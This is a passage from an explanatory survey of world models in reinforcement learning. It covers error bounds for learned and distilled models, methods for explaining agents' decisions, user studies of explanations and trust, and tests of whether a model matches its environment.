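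|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P)).

For the same errors, this gives 1.6 at γ = 0.9 and 66.8 at γ = 0.99.

Lobel and Parr also prove that no better bound is possible under these conditions. For example, a robot that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If a model puts the reward at 0.99 and wrongly includes a 2% chance per step of a permanent breakdown, the value in the model is only 33.2. These small one-step errors make the long-term prediction 66.8 too low, exactly as much as the bound allows.

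The lemma also bounds the loss from planning with a wrong model. If the agent adopts the policy that looks best in the model, it loses at most twice the model's error in value, compared with the truly best policy. The factor of two arises because the model may both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one.

The bound requires small errors in every state, which nobody can confirm by sampling a continuous environment. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the bound that instead uses the average error on the recorded data. This version adds a term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data, so it is tightest when the two policies are the same.

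### From exact equivalence to a distance

The simulation lemma applies to pairs of MDPs with the same states, but a compressed model has far fewer states than the environment, so researchers use bisimulation to compare the two. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and their rewards and next states meet Li, Walsh and Littman's condition for merging states without loss. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to Kemeny and Snell's 1960 work on merging the states of a Markov chain so that the result is still a Markov chain.

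Exact bisimulation is too strict for learned models. Two states with collision risks of 0.200 and 0.201 aren't equivalent, although merging them would do little harm. A bisimulation metric instead gives a distance between states, from 0 for equivalent states to 1 for the most different ones. For a fixed policy and rewards that span a range of 1, the distance d is the solution of

d(s₁, s₂) = (1 − γ) |R(s₁) − R(s₂)| + γ W(s₁, s₂).

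Here W measures the difference between the next-state distributions of s₁ and s₂ as the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Since W depends on d, d also reflects differences that appear only many steps later. The values of two states can differ by at most d/(1 − γ).

Another version uses labels instead of rewards. The distance is 1 if the labels differ and γW if they match. Suppose the warehouse shortcut takes one step and the trip then ends. In the morning the robot always delivers, while in the afternoon it collides with probability 0.2. Turning one distribution into the other moves 0.2 of the probability between "delivered" and "collided", which are at distance 1. At γ = 0.9, the distance between the morning and afternoon entrance states is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

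### Compressing the environment and the policy

Calculating these distances directly is impractical in a continuous environment with unknown dynamics. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) bounds them with quantities that can be estimated from experience. Its method, VAE-MDP, starts from a trained policy and learns a function φ that turns each state into a string of bits, along with a small MDP whose states are these strings. It also learns a distilled policy, which imitates the original but takes only the bits as input. If the original actions are continuous, the method learns a short list of abstract actions and a function ψ that translates them into real ones.

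The distilled policy can run in both the real environment and the small MDP. In the real environment, φ converts the current state into bits, the policy picks an abstract action, and ψ translates it into a real action. In the small MDP, the policy works with the bits alone, so a model checker can examine everything it might do.

One test task is CartPole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. The state consists of four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, the angle of the pole, and the speed of its tip. In the later version of the method, φ turns these into 9 bits, which allows 512 abstract states. Three of the bits are labels that mark an unsafe cart position, an unsafe pole angle, and the reset between episodes. The software copies these labels into the abstract state, so φ can never merge a safe state with an unsafe one. A neural network learns the other six bits.

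Two local losses measure the one-step errors. They are averages over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment for a long time:

L_R = average of |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = average share of probability that P̄(· | φ(s), a) misplaces

R̄ and P̄ are the rewards and transition probabilities of the small MDP. For L_P, the correct distribution is the distribution of the real next state after φ converts it into bits.

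VAE-MDP is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Training favors accurate reconstructions and predictable abstract states, but the easiest way to make abstract states predictable is to give every state the same bits. Delgrange and colleagues added several mechanisms to prevent this, such as replaying poorly represented transitions more often, and these made training slow and hard to tune.

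*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) introduced a successor, WAE-MDP, that avoids the problem. Its training objective includes the local losses, measured on the original policy's experience, whereas VAE-MDP reduces them only indirectly. Another term in the objective brings the distilled policy's long-run behavior in the small MDP closer to the original policy's behavior in the real environment.

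WAE-MDP also predicts the bits one at a time and lets each depend on the earlier ones. VAE-MDP predicts them independently, so it can produce impossible states, such as one that is both "goal" and "unsafe". The causal models that allow no influences within a step have the same problem.

### What the bounds guarantee

The average bound limits the typical distance between a real state and its abstract version:

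average of d(s, φ(s)) ≤ (L_R + γ L_P) / (1 − γ).

With L_R = 0.01 and L_P = 0.02 again, the bound at γ = 0.9 is (0.01 + 0.018)/0.1 = 0.28, compared with a maximum possible distance of 1. Delgrange and colleagues scale rewards to between −0.5 and 0.5, so values span a range of 10, and the average error in value is at most 0.28/0.1 = 2.8. This guarantee is meaningful but not strong. At γ = 0.99, the bound is (0.01 + 0.0198)/0.01 = 2.98, which guarantees nothing because the distance can never exceed 1.

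The version in the 2021 paper is slightly tighter because it doesn't divide L_R by 1 − γ. In the worst case it gives 0.19 and 1.99, which are the same shares of the range as in the original simulation lemma. The bound is essentially that lemma with average errors instead of worst-case ones, and it is just as loose over long horizons. At γ = 0.99, L_P has to be below about 0.01 for the bound to be informative, even if the model predicts rewards perfectly.

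The pairwise bound applies to any two states s₁ and s₂ that φ merges:

d(s₁, s₂) ≤ (L_R + γ L_P) / (1 − γ) × (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)),

where ξ(s) is the share of time that the distilled policy spends in state s. Suppose the robot is in s₁ one time in a thousand and in s₂ half the time. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.28 × (1,000 + 2), or about 281. The distance can never exceed 1, so the robot gets no guarantee about s₁.

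This happens because rare states hardly affect an average. Suppose the robot enters the shortcut at one step in a thousand, and the model puts the collision risk at 0 when it is really 0.2. The mistake adds only 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 to L_P. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 between s₁ and s₂, the average bound would have to be about 0.0001. In a continuous environment, each exact state usually has probability zero. The pairwise bound is then infinite, so only the average bound is usable in practice.

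### Estimating the losses

Calculating L_P exactly would require the true transition probabilities, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper limit on it from recorded steps. For each step, they subtract from 1 the probability that the small MDP assigned to the abstract state that followed, then average the results. By their formula, about 33,400 steps are enough to estimate both losses to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, however many states there are. The formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which normally assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps of one run are not independent.

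An error of 0.01 in L_P is also large at γ = 0.99, because the average bound multiplies L_P by 99. The error changes the bound by almost 1, the entire range of the distance. Reducing that change to 0.1 would take about 3.3 million steps.

When the environment is random, the estimate can be far too high. If the shortcut has a collision risk of 0.2 and the model predicts exactly that risk, the true loss is zero, but the estimate averages 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The 2021 paper suggests that the true loss will often be lower than the estimate for similar reasons. If every action has a single outcome, the estimate equals the true loss. The standard versions of CartPole and several of the other test tasks are deterministic except when an episode restarts, so most of the loss measured there is probably real. It comes from compression, because the bits given to the model don't specify the cart's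 exact position.

### Results on five control tasks

Delgrange and colleagues tested WAE-MDP on CartPole and four other standard tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), and swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum). They trained the original policies with common model-free methods and ran the distillation five times per task. For each task, they verified the distilled policy that had the best trade-off between performance and losses. The table shows their results for γ = 0.99, with the average bound calculated from their losses.

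| Task | Abstract states | L_R | L_P | Average bound | Difference in value | Discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 40 | 3.7 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 39 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 68 | 2.2 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 56 | 4.3 | 0.035 |

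The average bound is at least 15 in every task, although the distance can't exceed 1. With these losses, the bound would be informative only for effective horizons below about 7 steps in LunarLander and below 2 to 4 steps in the other tasks, depending on the task. VAE-MDP had similar transition losses, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. The 2021 paper describes these losses as upper limits on the average distance, but its inequality also multiplies them by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99.

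The models seem to be much better than the bound guarantees. The "difference in value" column compares the value of the starting state in the small MDP with the average from real episodes. The differences range from 0.04 to 4.3, while values can span a range of 100 if the rewards are scaled as the theory requires. The bound is probably loose because the proof treats all abstract states as maximally different from one another. If the cart ends up in a state nearly identical to the one the model predicted, the error counts as much as a completely wrong prediction. Still, a small difference in one value is weaker evidence than a working bound, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

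The distilled policies earned about as much reward as the originals, and sometimes more. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that distillation can remove some of the original policy's erratic behavior, because the distilled policy treats similar states alike. WAE-MDP distilled policies up to ten times faster than VAE-MDP, which sometimes needed its entire training budget to match the original. When the two methods' policies performed similarly, WAE-MDP's losses were similar to or lower than VAE-MDP's.

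The method has so far been limited to small problems. Delgrange and colleagues cut their LunarLander model from 16 bits to 14 to make verification easier, since each extra bit doubles the number of states. They also found it laborious to distill policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

The last column of the table shows the time-to-failure checks, which test whether the agent fails before the episode ends. Failure means an unsafe position or angle in CartPole, missing the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, not landing safely in LunarLander, and ending outside the safe region in Pendulum. The values are discounted probabilities, in which a failure after t steps counts as only γᵗ of a failure. CartPole's 0.032 could therefore mean a 3.2% chance of failing immediately or an 8.7% chance of failing after 100 steps.

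These numbers also describe the small MDP, so MountainCar's value of 0 means that the distilled policy never fails in that MDP. For the real environment, the theorem allows an average error of up to 99 × 0.38, or about 38, in a quantity that can't exceed 1. The check therefore doesn't rule out any failure rate in the real environment, and confidence in the result depends on the empirical evidence that the model is good.

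### What the guarantee covers

Even with much smaller losses, the guarantee would apply only to the distilled policy. If an operator deploys the original policy because it scores slightly higher, the model checker's results no longer apply. The distilled policy is also easier to explain, because it chooses its abstract action from the bits alone, so the abstract state contains everything the choice depends on.

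The guarantee is also an average over the states the distilled policy visits. Because the distilled policy imitates the original imperfectly, it can reach states the original never reached, where it has had no training. Delgrange and colleagues propose training the original policy from random starting states, or letting the distilled policy choose some of the actions while the model is learning. If the warehouse later adds more forklifts, someone has to estimate the losses again.

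Another assumption is that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to any state it has visited. Tasks that restart after each episode satisfy this. The assumption fails if a serious collision puts the robot out of service permanently, because a long-run average would then reflect only the time after the collision, when the robot makes no deliveries.

In his 2026 paper, Delgrange himself calls current estimates of abstraction error conservative and often static, because they assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. He also considers it brittle to train a policy first and verify it afterwards, and wants agents to verify their models while they learn.

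### Checkable, but hardly readable

A model whose states are strings such as 011010110 is not readable in the usual sense, because a computer can check all its probabilities but no person can follow them as rules. CartPole's small MDP has 1,024 combinations of state and action, each with probabilities for all 512 possible next states, which makes about 524,000 numbers. LunarLander's has about 805 million.

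The autoencoder helps a little, because its decoder can turn any string of bits back into a typical real state. The 2021 paper mentions this as a way to make the model explainable. An analyst could find the most likely path to a failure, decode each step, and see the cart drift to one side and the pole begin to tip. But the decoder gives only a typical example of each abstract state. It doesn't show why φ merged certain states, or how the learned bits relate to anything a person would name.

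Labels contribute more. They account for 3 of the 9 bits in CartPole, 7 of the 14 in LunarLander and 8 of the 13 in Acrobot, so a person can read a fair part of each abstract state. They also let people ask and answer questions in familiar terms, such as how likely the pole is to reach an unsafe angle before the episode ends. An analyst could compare the answers for different first actions to explain what each choice leads to, even though the calculation behind them is unreadable.

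However, people have to write the labels as formulas that software can apply to any state. This is easy when the state includes the pole's angle and much harder when it is a camera image. Without a label for forklifts, users cannot ask about them, and φ may merge states with and without a forklift.

A wrong label can also make a correct check misleading. As printed, the 2023 paper's formula for CartPole labels the pole unsafe when its angle is at least 0.15 radians, which covers leaning in only one direction. This may be a slip in the notation, but if the software used the same formula, the model checker would count a pole falling the other way as safe.

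## Using the model to explain what the agent did

A manager who sees the warehouse robot turn into the corridor may want to know what the robot will do next, why it didn't take the shortcut, what would make it take the shortcut, or how it behaves in general. Each question requires a different computation.

### What happens next

Predicting what comes next requires only a rollout of the model. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes how to turn a rollout into sentences. If the agent has no world model, a separate program can learn one. Classifiers translate the predicted states into concepts, such as "next to a forest", and the results of actions into outcomes the designer has marked as good or bad, such as "in a trap". A template then forms sentences from the agent's most common action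 and the predicted situations and outcomes.

In a random environment, the software can follow the most probable transition at each step, but this hides risks. If a trip through the shortcut has a 0.1 probability of collision, the most probable trip ends in a delivery, so the explanation would leave out collisions. Yet a robot that makes seven such trips is more likely than not to collide at least once. The software can instead keep all the transitions and their probabilities, but this makes the explanation longer.

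### Why not another action

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind, which researchers call the foil. Software can run both the agent's policy and the foil through the world model and report the differences. However, users rarely specify a whole policy. They might ask why the agent didn't go right as far as the wall and then up, without saying what it should have done next.

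van der Waa and colleagues fill this gap by adding a bonus to the agent's own values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).

Here Q_t(s, a) is the value the agent has learned for action a in state s, and Q_I is a bonus for the actions in the user's question. The foil policy chooses actions by Q_f. The bonus is proportional to exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the current state, so by d = 3σ it has almost vanished and the foil policy matches the agent's own again.

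The explanation also depends on how the software compares the two rollouts. Suppose the possible consequences of the corridor are "in the corridor" and "delivered", while those of the shortcut are "in the shortcut", "delivered" and "collided". A list of what only the agent's policy leads to contains just "in the corridor", which doesn't explain the agent's choice. To include the collision, the software must also list what only the shortcut leads to. Van der Waa and colleagues allow both the one-way list and the two-way list.

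Madumal and colleagues answer the same type of question by comparing causal chains. In one StarCraft example, a user asks why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks. The answer is that more supply depots help it reach its goal of destroying more units and buildings. To keep answers short, the software includes only the start and end of each chain.

Contrastive explanations aren't always easier to use than complete ones. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differs from a policy the user already knows. The complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. A contrastive description leaves out what the two policies share, but the reader has to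 keep the known policy in mind.

Comparing rollouts also can't establish what would have happened on one particular occasion. Suppose a boat heads north and a hidden current carries it 3 meters east. If someone asks where it would have ended up on another heading, an ordinary world model averages over all the currents it has seen, although the boat's drift reveals what the current was this time. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained on ordinary transitions can't answer such questions by itself. Its remedy is to add the predicted effect of changing the action to the observed outcome:

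estimated outcome = observed outcome + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a),

where μ(z, a) is the model's prediction for action a in state z. If the model predicts 10 meters of travel in either direction, the estimate for a westward heading is 10 meters west plus the same 3 meters east, or 7 meters west.

This assumes that changing the action makes about the same difference every time. That suits a steady current but not a forklift, since leaving a minute later would make no difference to most trips but would prevent a collision on a few. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use counterfactual world models in training to separate the effects of an agent's actions from luck. They found such models easier to learn than ordinary ones when the environment's own changes are harder to predict than the effects of actions.

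### Answers in the user's own concepts

In the methods above, designers choose the concepts. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) starts from the user's concepts and trains a classifier to recognize each one in the agent's states. The user then proposes another plan, and the software explains why it would fail or have a higher cost than the agent's plan. The agent's own model can be a neural network or a simulator, as long as the software can sample from it.

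If the plan fails, the software finds the first action that fails and lists the concepts that are absent at that point. It then samples similar states by taking random walks from the two plans. As in the cautious method for learning planning rules, it removes from the list every concept that is absent when the action succeeds. In a modified version of the game Montezuma's Revenge, this process could show that moving left failed because the precondition "skull not on left" was false.

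Unlike the cautious method, this one can detect when concepts are missing. In the warehouse, trip 1 succeeded with the same parcel and battery level as trip 4, which ended in a collision. If the user had named only the parcel and the battery, the software would eliminate both and report that it needs more concepts.

If the user's plan works but costs more than the agent's, the software looks for a lower bound on the cost of each action. In the modified game, attacking costs at least 500 whenever the skull is on the left, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. The bound is the lowest cost found in the samples, so the true minimum may be lower.

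A concept can also survive the elimination just because it is common. Suppose it holds in 90% of states, the classifier is perfect, and the software initially gives the concept a 50% chance of being a precondition. After ten successful samples that all contain the concept, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.9¹⁰), or about 74%. For a concept that holds in half of states, it would be 99.9%. Sreedharan and colleagues calculate such probabilities while allowing for classifier errors. Their software found the right precondition or cost in every test, although in one case it gave the right answer a probability of only 51% because the concept was common.

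### What would have had to be different

Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, look for a change to the environment that would make the agent act as the user expected. In their example, a taxi starts by driving away from its passenger. The software removes the walls from its model of the environment and retrains the agent, but the taxi still drives away. The software then removes the need for fuel and retrains the agent. This time the taxi goes straight to the passenger, which suggests that the user didn't know the taxi needed fuel.

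The software searches for the smallest number of changes that works, where each change affects one element of the model, such as a precondition. This can be slow because it has to retrain the agent for each combination. With 50 possible changes, there are 20,875 combinations of one, two or three. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore limited the search to three changes, reused earlier policies and tested some changes in groups. In one environment, this made the search more than seven times as fast. In the worst single-agent environment, the fast version reached 84% agreement with the actions the user expected. The researchers used simulated users and left tests with people to future work.

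Several small changes may explain a decision equally well. Suppose the probability of a collision on the shortcut is 0.1 and the penalty for a collision is C. The shortcut is then worth 7 − 0.1C, compared with 6 for the corridor. The robot would switch to the shortcut if someone removed the forklifts or reduced the penalty below 10. Each is a single change, so counting changes gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

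Retraining also shows only what a newly trained agent would do. A robot that has already learned to avoid the shortcut might keep avoiding it after the forklifts are gone.

Singh and colleagues instead ask what the existing agent would have needed to see. They add a reverse world model to DreamerV3. The user names the action they wanted, and the ordinary world model predicts the state that would follow. The reverse model uses that state and the action to generate an earlier state, which a decoder turns into an image. In the paper's illustration, a robot ignores a pallet of the wrong color, and the image shows the color that would have led it to act.

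The reverse model trains on the same recorded experience as the ordinary one, but in reverse order and without the rewards. The software pairs each image with the action that led to it, and the model learns to predict the previous state. By Bayes' rule, its target is

P(s | s′, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) d(s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chose action a in state s, and d(s) is how often s occurs in the data. The model therefore favors states in which the agent usually chose that action. However, the recordings also include choices by earlier versions of the policy, and Singh and colleagues don't report checking that the final policy chooses the desired action in the generated states.

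### What the agent does in general

Someone who works with a robot every day needs a summary of its policy as well as explanations of single choices. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that lets robots describe their policies and answer questions about them. The system turns states into lists of yes-or-no facts and searches for combinations that tend to occur with each action. For example, the warehouse robot might report that it takes the corridor when it is at the entrance in the afternoon. Van der Waa and colleagues object that this describes what the agent does but not why, because it leaves out the consequences of those actions.

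Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, include what happens after each action. Their Abstract Policy Graph has a node for each group of similar states, and its arrows give the probabilities of moving between groups under the policy. The software first groups states by the policy's action. It then measures the importance of each yes-or-no feature within a group as

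|v₁ − v₀| √(p₁p₀),

where v₁ and v₀ are the average values of states with and without the feature, and p₁ and p₀ are their shares of the group. The software splits a group on its most important feature and repeats this until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold. Finally, it calculates the arrows' probabilities from recorded transitions.

Suppose the robot always takes the shortcut, which is worth 8 in the morning and −4 in the afternoon. If half of the recorded states fall in each period, the importance of the time of day is 12 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 6. With a threshold of 1, the software makes a separate node for each period. The parcel's color has an importance of 0 and never causes a split. But if only one recorded state in 200 falls in the afternoon, the importance of the time of day is about 0.85, which is below the threshold. The graph then has a single node with a tiny average risk,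 and it doesn't show that the shortcut is dangerous in the afternoon.

Topin and Veloso tested this on an artificial manufacturing task in which some items require others. The number of possible states doubled with every item and reached about a billion, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. The graph always predicted the agent's later actions correctly when the task was deterministic, but when it was random, accuracy declined for actions further in the future. One likely reason is that all the states in a node share the same average probabilities, even if they lead to different states.

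Readers can't use such a graph to answer "why not" questions, because the software discards transitions for actions the policy wouldn't take. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes later versions that use decision trees to form groups or label each node with named facts. Labels should make the nodes easier to read, but Topin and Veloso had only begun a user study when they published their method.

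### Tests with people

The simplest studies ask people which explanations they prefer. Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations, and they tended to prefer those that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. In Sreedharan and colleagues' study, 19 of 20 people preferred an explanation that named a missing precondition to one that only named the failed action. When the explanations were about cost, 16 of 20 preferred the one based on concepts to a list of the cost of each step.

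Sreedharan and colleagues also tested what people learned. Students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. When they broke this rule, one group saw the missing precondition, and the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that an agent supposedly focuses on. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average, and the second in 134. But the students were learning a rule of the game, so the study doesn't show that they could predict an agent's behavior.

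Madumal and colleagues tested how well people could predict an agent's actions. They divided 120 people evenly into four groups, who watched clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Three groups could ask why the agent took or didn't take an action, and each group received a different type of explanation. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. They scored 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, for a maximum of 16.

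| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal chains | 10.90 |
| Causal chains with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Causal chains led to significantly better predictions than no explanation or a list of variables, but the more detailed chains did not. A person who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, so people without explanations had learned little that helped them predict the agent. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the group with causal chains earned 68% of the possible points and the group without explanations earned 53%. The improvement was moderate and depended on a causal graph that experts had drawn.

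Singh and colleagues tested whether people could diagnose an agent's failures. They modified the game Crafter so that a robot had to make coffee from a fictional recipe, with ingredients such as lava, so that people could not rely on common sense. They trained four agents in unchanging environments and then altered something in each one. The 70 participants watched videos of the resulting failures and saw four snapshots from each video. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with an image from the reverse world model. Participants identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

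| Change to the environment | Correct with images | Correct without images |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The images helped with every failure, although most people still missed the removal of a non-essential object. People who saw the images also reported higher satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. People spent around three and a half minutes on each failure with or without the images.

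However, the study's design favored the images. The researchers deliberately overfitted the agents to their training environments, so the generated images probably resembled the environment before the change. Participants could then look for the difference between two pictures. An ordinary screenshot from training might have helped just as much, but no group received one. The fixed lists also made the task easier than diagnosing a robot in a real warehouse, where nobody provides a list of possible causes. Singh and colleagues hope that users could go on to control an agent by changing its environment, but they did not test this.

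People also predicted better with explanations in other studies, but some of these studies were very small. Zhang and colleagues asked eight experts in strategy games to predict what would happen a few steps later. With causal graphs, all eight answers were correct, compared with four of eight when the experts could instead browse earlier states and see which features had influenced the agent. If these were 16 independent answers, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and the researchers call the study exploratory. A loop in the graph also confused one expert until the experimenter explained it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports better predictions and higher ratings than a baseline when explanations covered how several agents' tasks depend on one another.

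### Better predictions or just more confidence

Explanations can help people predict some agents better, but people's own impressions are a poor measure of how much they have learned. In the StarCraft study, the group given causal chains predicted the agent better than the group given no explanations, but didn't rate its understanding or trust significantly higher. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

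In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people chess tactics using recommended moves. Some learners read useful explanations, such as that a move attacks the king and rook at once, while others read empty ones, such as that the move is the most advantageous, which they already knew. Learners found both kinds about equally satisfying, but those who read the useful ones did better on later puzzles. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study doesn't test world models, but it shows why comparing an explanation with no explanation is too easy a test. In the coffee study, almost any additional image might have raised satisfaction ratings, but an uninformative one would be unlikely to raise the number of correct diagnoses so much.

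*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) found a similar mismatch when people tried to work out what triggered an agent's behavior. Users of an interactive query tool were more satisfied and felt more in control than people who watched selected video highlights. But only two of the eight tool users initially guessed the correct trigger, compared with four of the five who watched highlights. With 13 people, this difference could easily be chance, but it is another reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of understanding.

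More trust can also be harmful. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes trust, a user's state of mind, from trustworthiness, which depends on the system's competence and reliability. Trust is well calibrated if people rely on a system when it is reliable and stop when it isn't. Singh and colleagues measured only the amount of trust, which rose for agents that had failed every time. Some of that trust may have been in the error reports, which were useful, but the study didn't test whether people knew when to rely on the agents or the reports.

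Evidence from other types of AI suggests that people often don't know this. In experiments with language-model assistants, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that how much people relied on the assistants didn't significantly track the assistants' ability unless people received feedback on the correct answers. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong.

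A direct test for world models would give some managers an accurate model of the warehouse and others the model that puts the collision probability at zero, and let them decide whether to send the robot through the shortcut. If both groups sent it equally often, the explanations would have increased trust without making it more justified. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users actively consider why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it. A manager who did this might ask how many trips the zero estimate was based on and learn that it was only ten.

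## Measuring whether the model matches the environment

A manager who learns that the model's collision estimate came from only ten trips has good reason to doubt it. Finding out how wrong the estimate is requires comparing the model's predictions with the environment. The easiest measures are how often the model predicts the next step correctly and how much reward the agent earns, but both can be high even when the model has a serious error.

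### Why accuracy and reward are weak evidence

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut on one trip in ten and collides on a tenth of those trips. A model that rules out collisions still predicts the result of 99% of all trips correctly. But those collisions lower the shortcut's value from 8 to 2, so a model that ignores them recommends the wrong route.

Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, show that a drop in score can come from only a few of the differences between a world model and the real environment. Their agent scored 21 in a world model of Pong, but only 15 in a version of the game where the screen went black at 15 steps. To find out which blackouts lowered the score, they reran the game, replacing the real steps with the world model's predictions at various combinations of moments, and measured how the score changed. Only two of the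 15 blackouts were responsible, and the agent lost the points more than 50 steps later. An average error that counts all 15 equally is therefore a poor guide to the score.

High reward is weak evidence that a model is accurate, because an agent can make the right choice with a wrong model. If the model's collision probability were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the shortcut would appear to be worth −22. The robot would take the corridor and earn 6, as it would with a perfect model. Other parts of the agent can also make up for a poor model, as they seem to in the Atari agents that played far better than policies trained inside their world models.

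### A street map that doesn't hold together

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that a network can predict well even when its world model is incoherent. They trained neural networks on millions of routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions. Given part of a route, the networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest path between new pairs of intersections 97% of the time.

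Predicting a legal turn is an easy test because different places often allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. Players can drop a disk into any column that isn't full, so a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

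Vafa and colleagues' own tests compare longer continuations. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that have reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The distinction test uses routes that have reached different situations and checks whether the network picks out continuations that are possible in one but not the other. A perfect score on each test is 1. They also introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

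| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Without detours, the three networks looked equally good. The network trained on random walks had seen far more varied routes, and it was the only one that could recover from detours. But even it failed the compression test about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, some streets had impossible orientations and others ran above other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the distortions in the network's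 map.

### Comparing a rollout with what happened

The compression and distinction tests require an environment with finitely many states and no randomness. For continuous tasks, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define a perfect match between a latent world model and its environment. Let sₜ be the true state at step t and aₜ the action. An encoder turns the observations and actions so far into a vector zₜ, and the learned dynamics f̂ predict the next vector. After a few initial steps, two conditions must hold:

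f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁

if two situations have the same z, they have the same s

Under the first condition, predicting a step inside the model gives the same vector as taking that step in the real environment and encoding the new observation. The second condition rules out an encoder that maps every observation to the same vector, since its predictions would be perfect but useless. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model that meets both conditions "faithful", in the sense of fidelity.

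To test the first condition, they start the model at the beginning of a recorded episode and give it the recorded actions, but no further observations. After H steps, they compare the predicted vector ẑ_H with the vector z_H that the encoder infers from the real observations. They call the result latent rollout consistency:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

The score is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The second condition is tested with probes trained to recover the true positions and velocities from z. A successful probe supports the condition but doesn't prove it.

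This measure is suitable only for environments with little randomness. If the robot collides at random on 10% of its trips through the shortcut, a model that forecasts 0.1 every time is exactly right, but its R² is 0 because 0.1 is also the average. In such cases, a better measure is the probability the model gives to what happened, which OneLife uses.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested what each measure can detect by giving a planner a perfect simulator of CartPole and damaging the simulator in three ways.

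| Damage | Recovering the state with probes | Rollout consistency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the predictions | Perfect | Fell | Fell |
| Noise in the predictions, with the state variables scrambled together | Perfect with nonlinear probes, poor with linear ones | Fell | Fell |
| Noise in the encoder, with exact predictions | Good | Collapsed | Could stay high |

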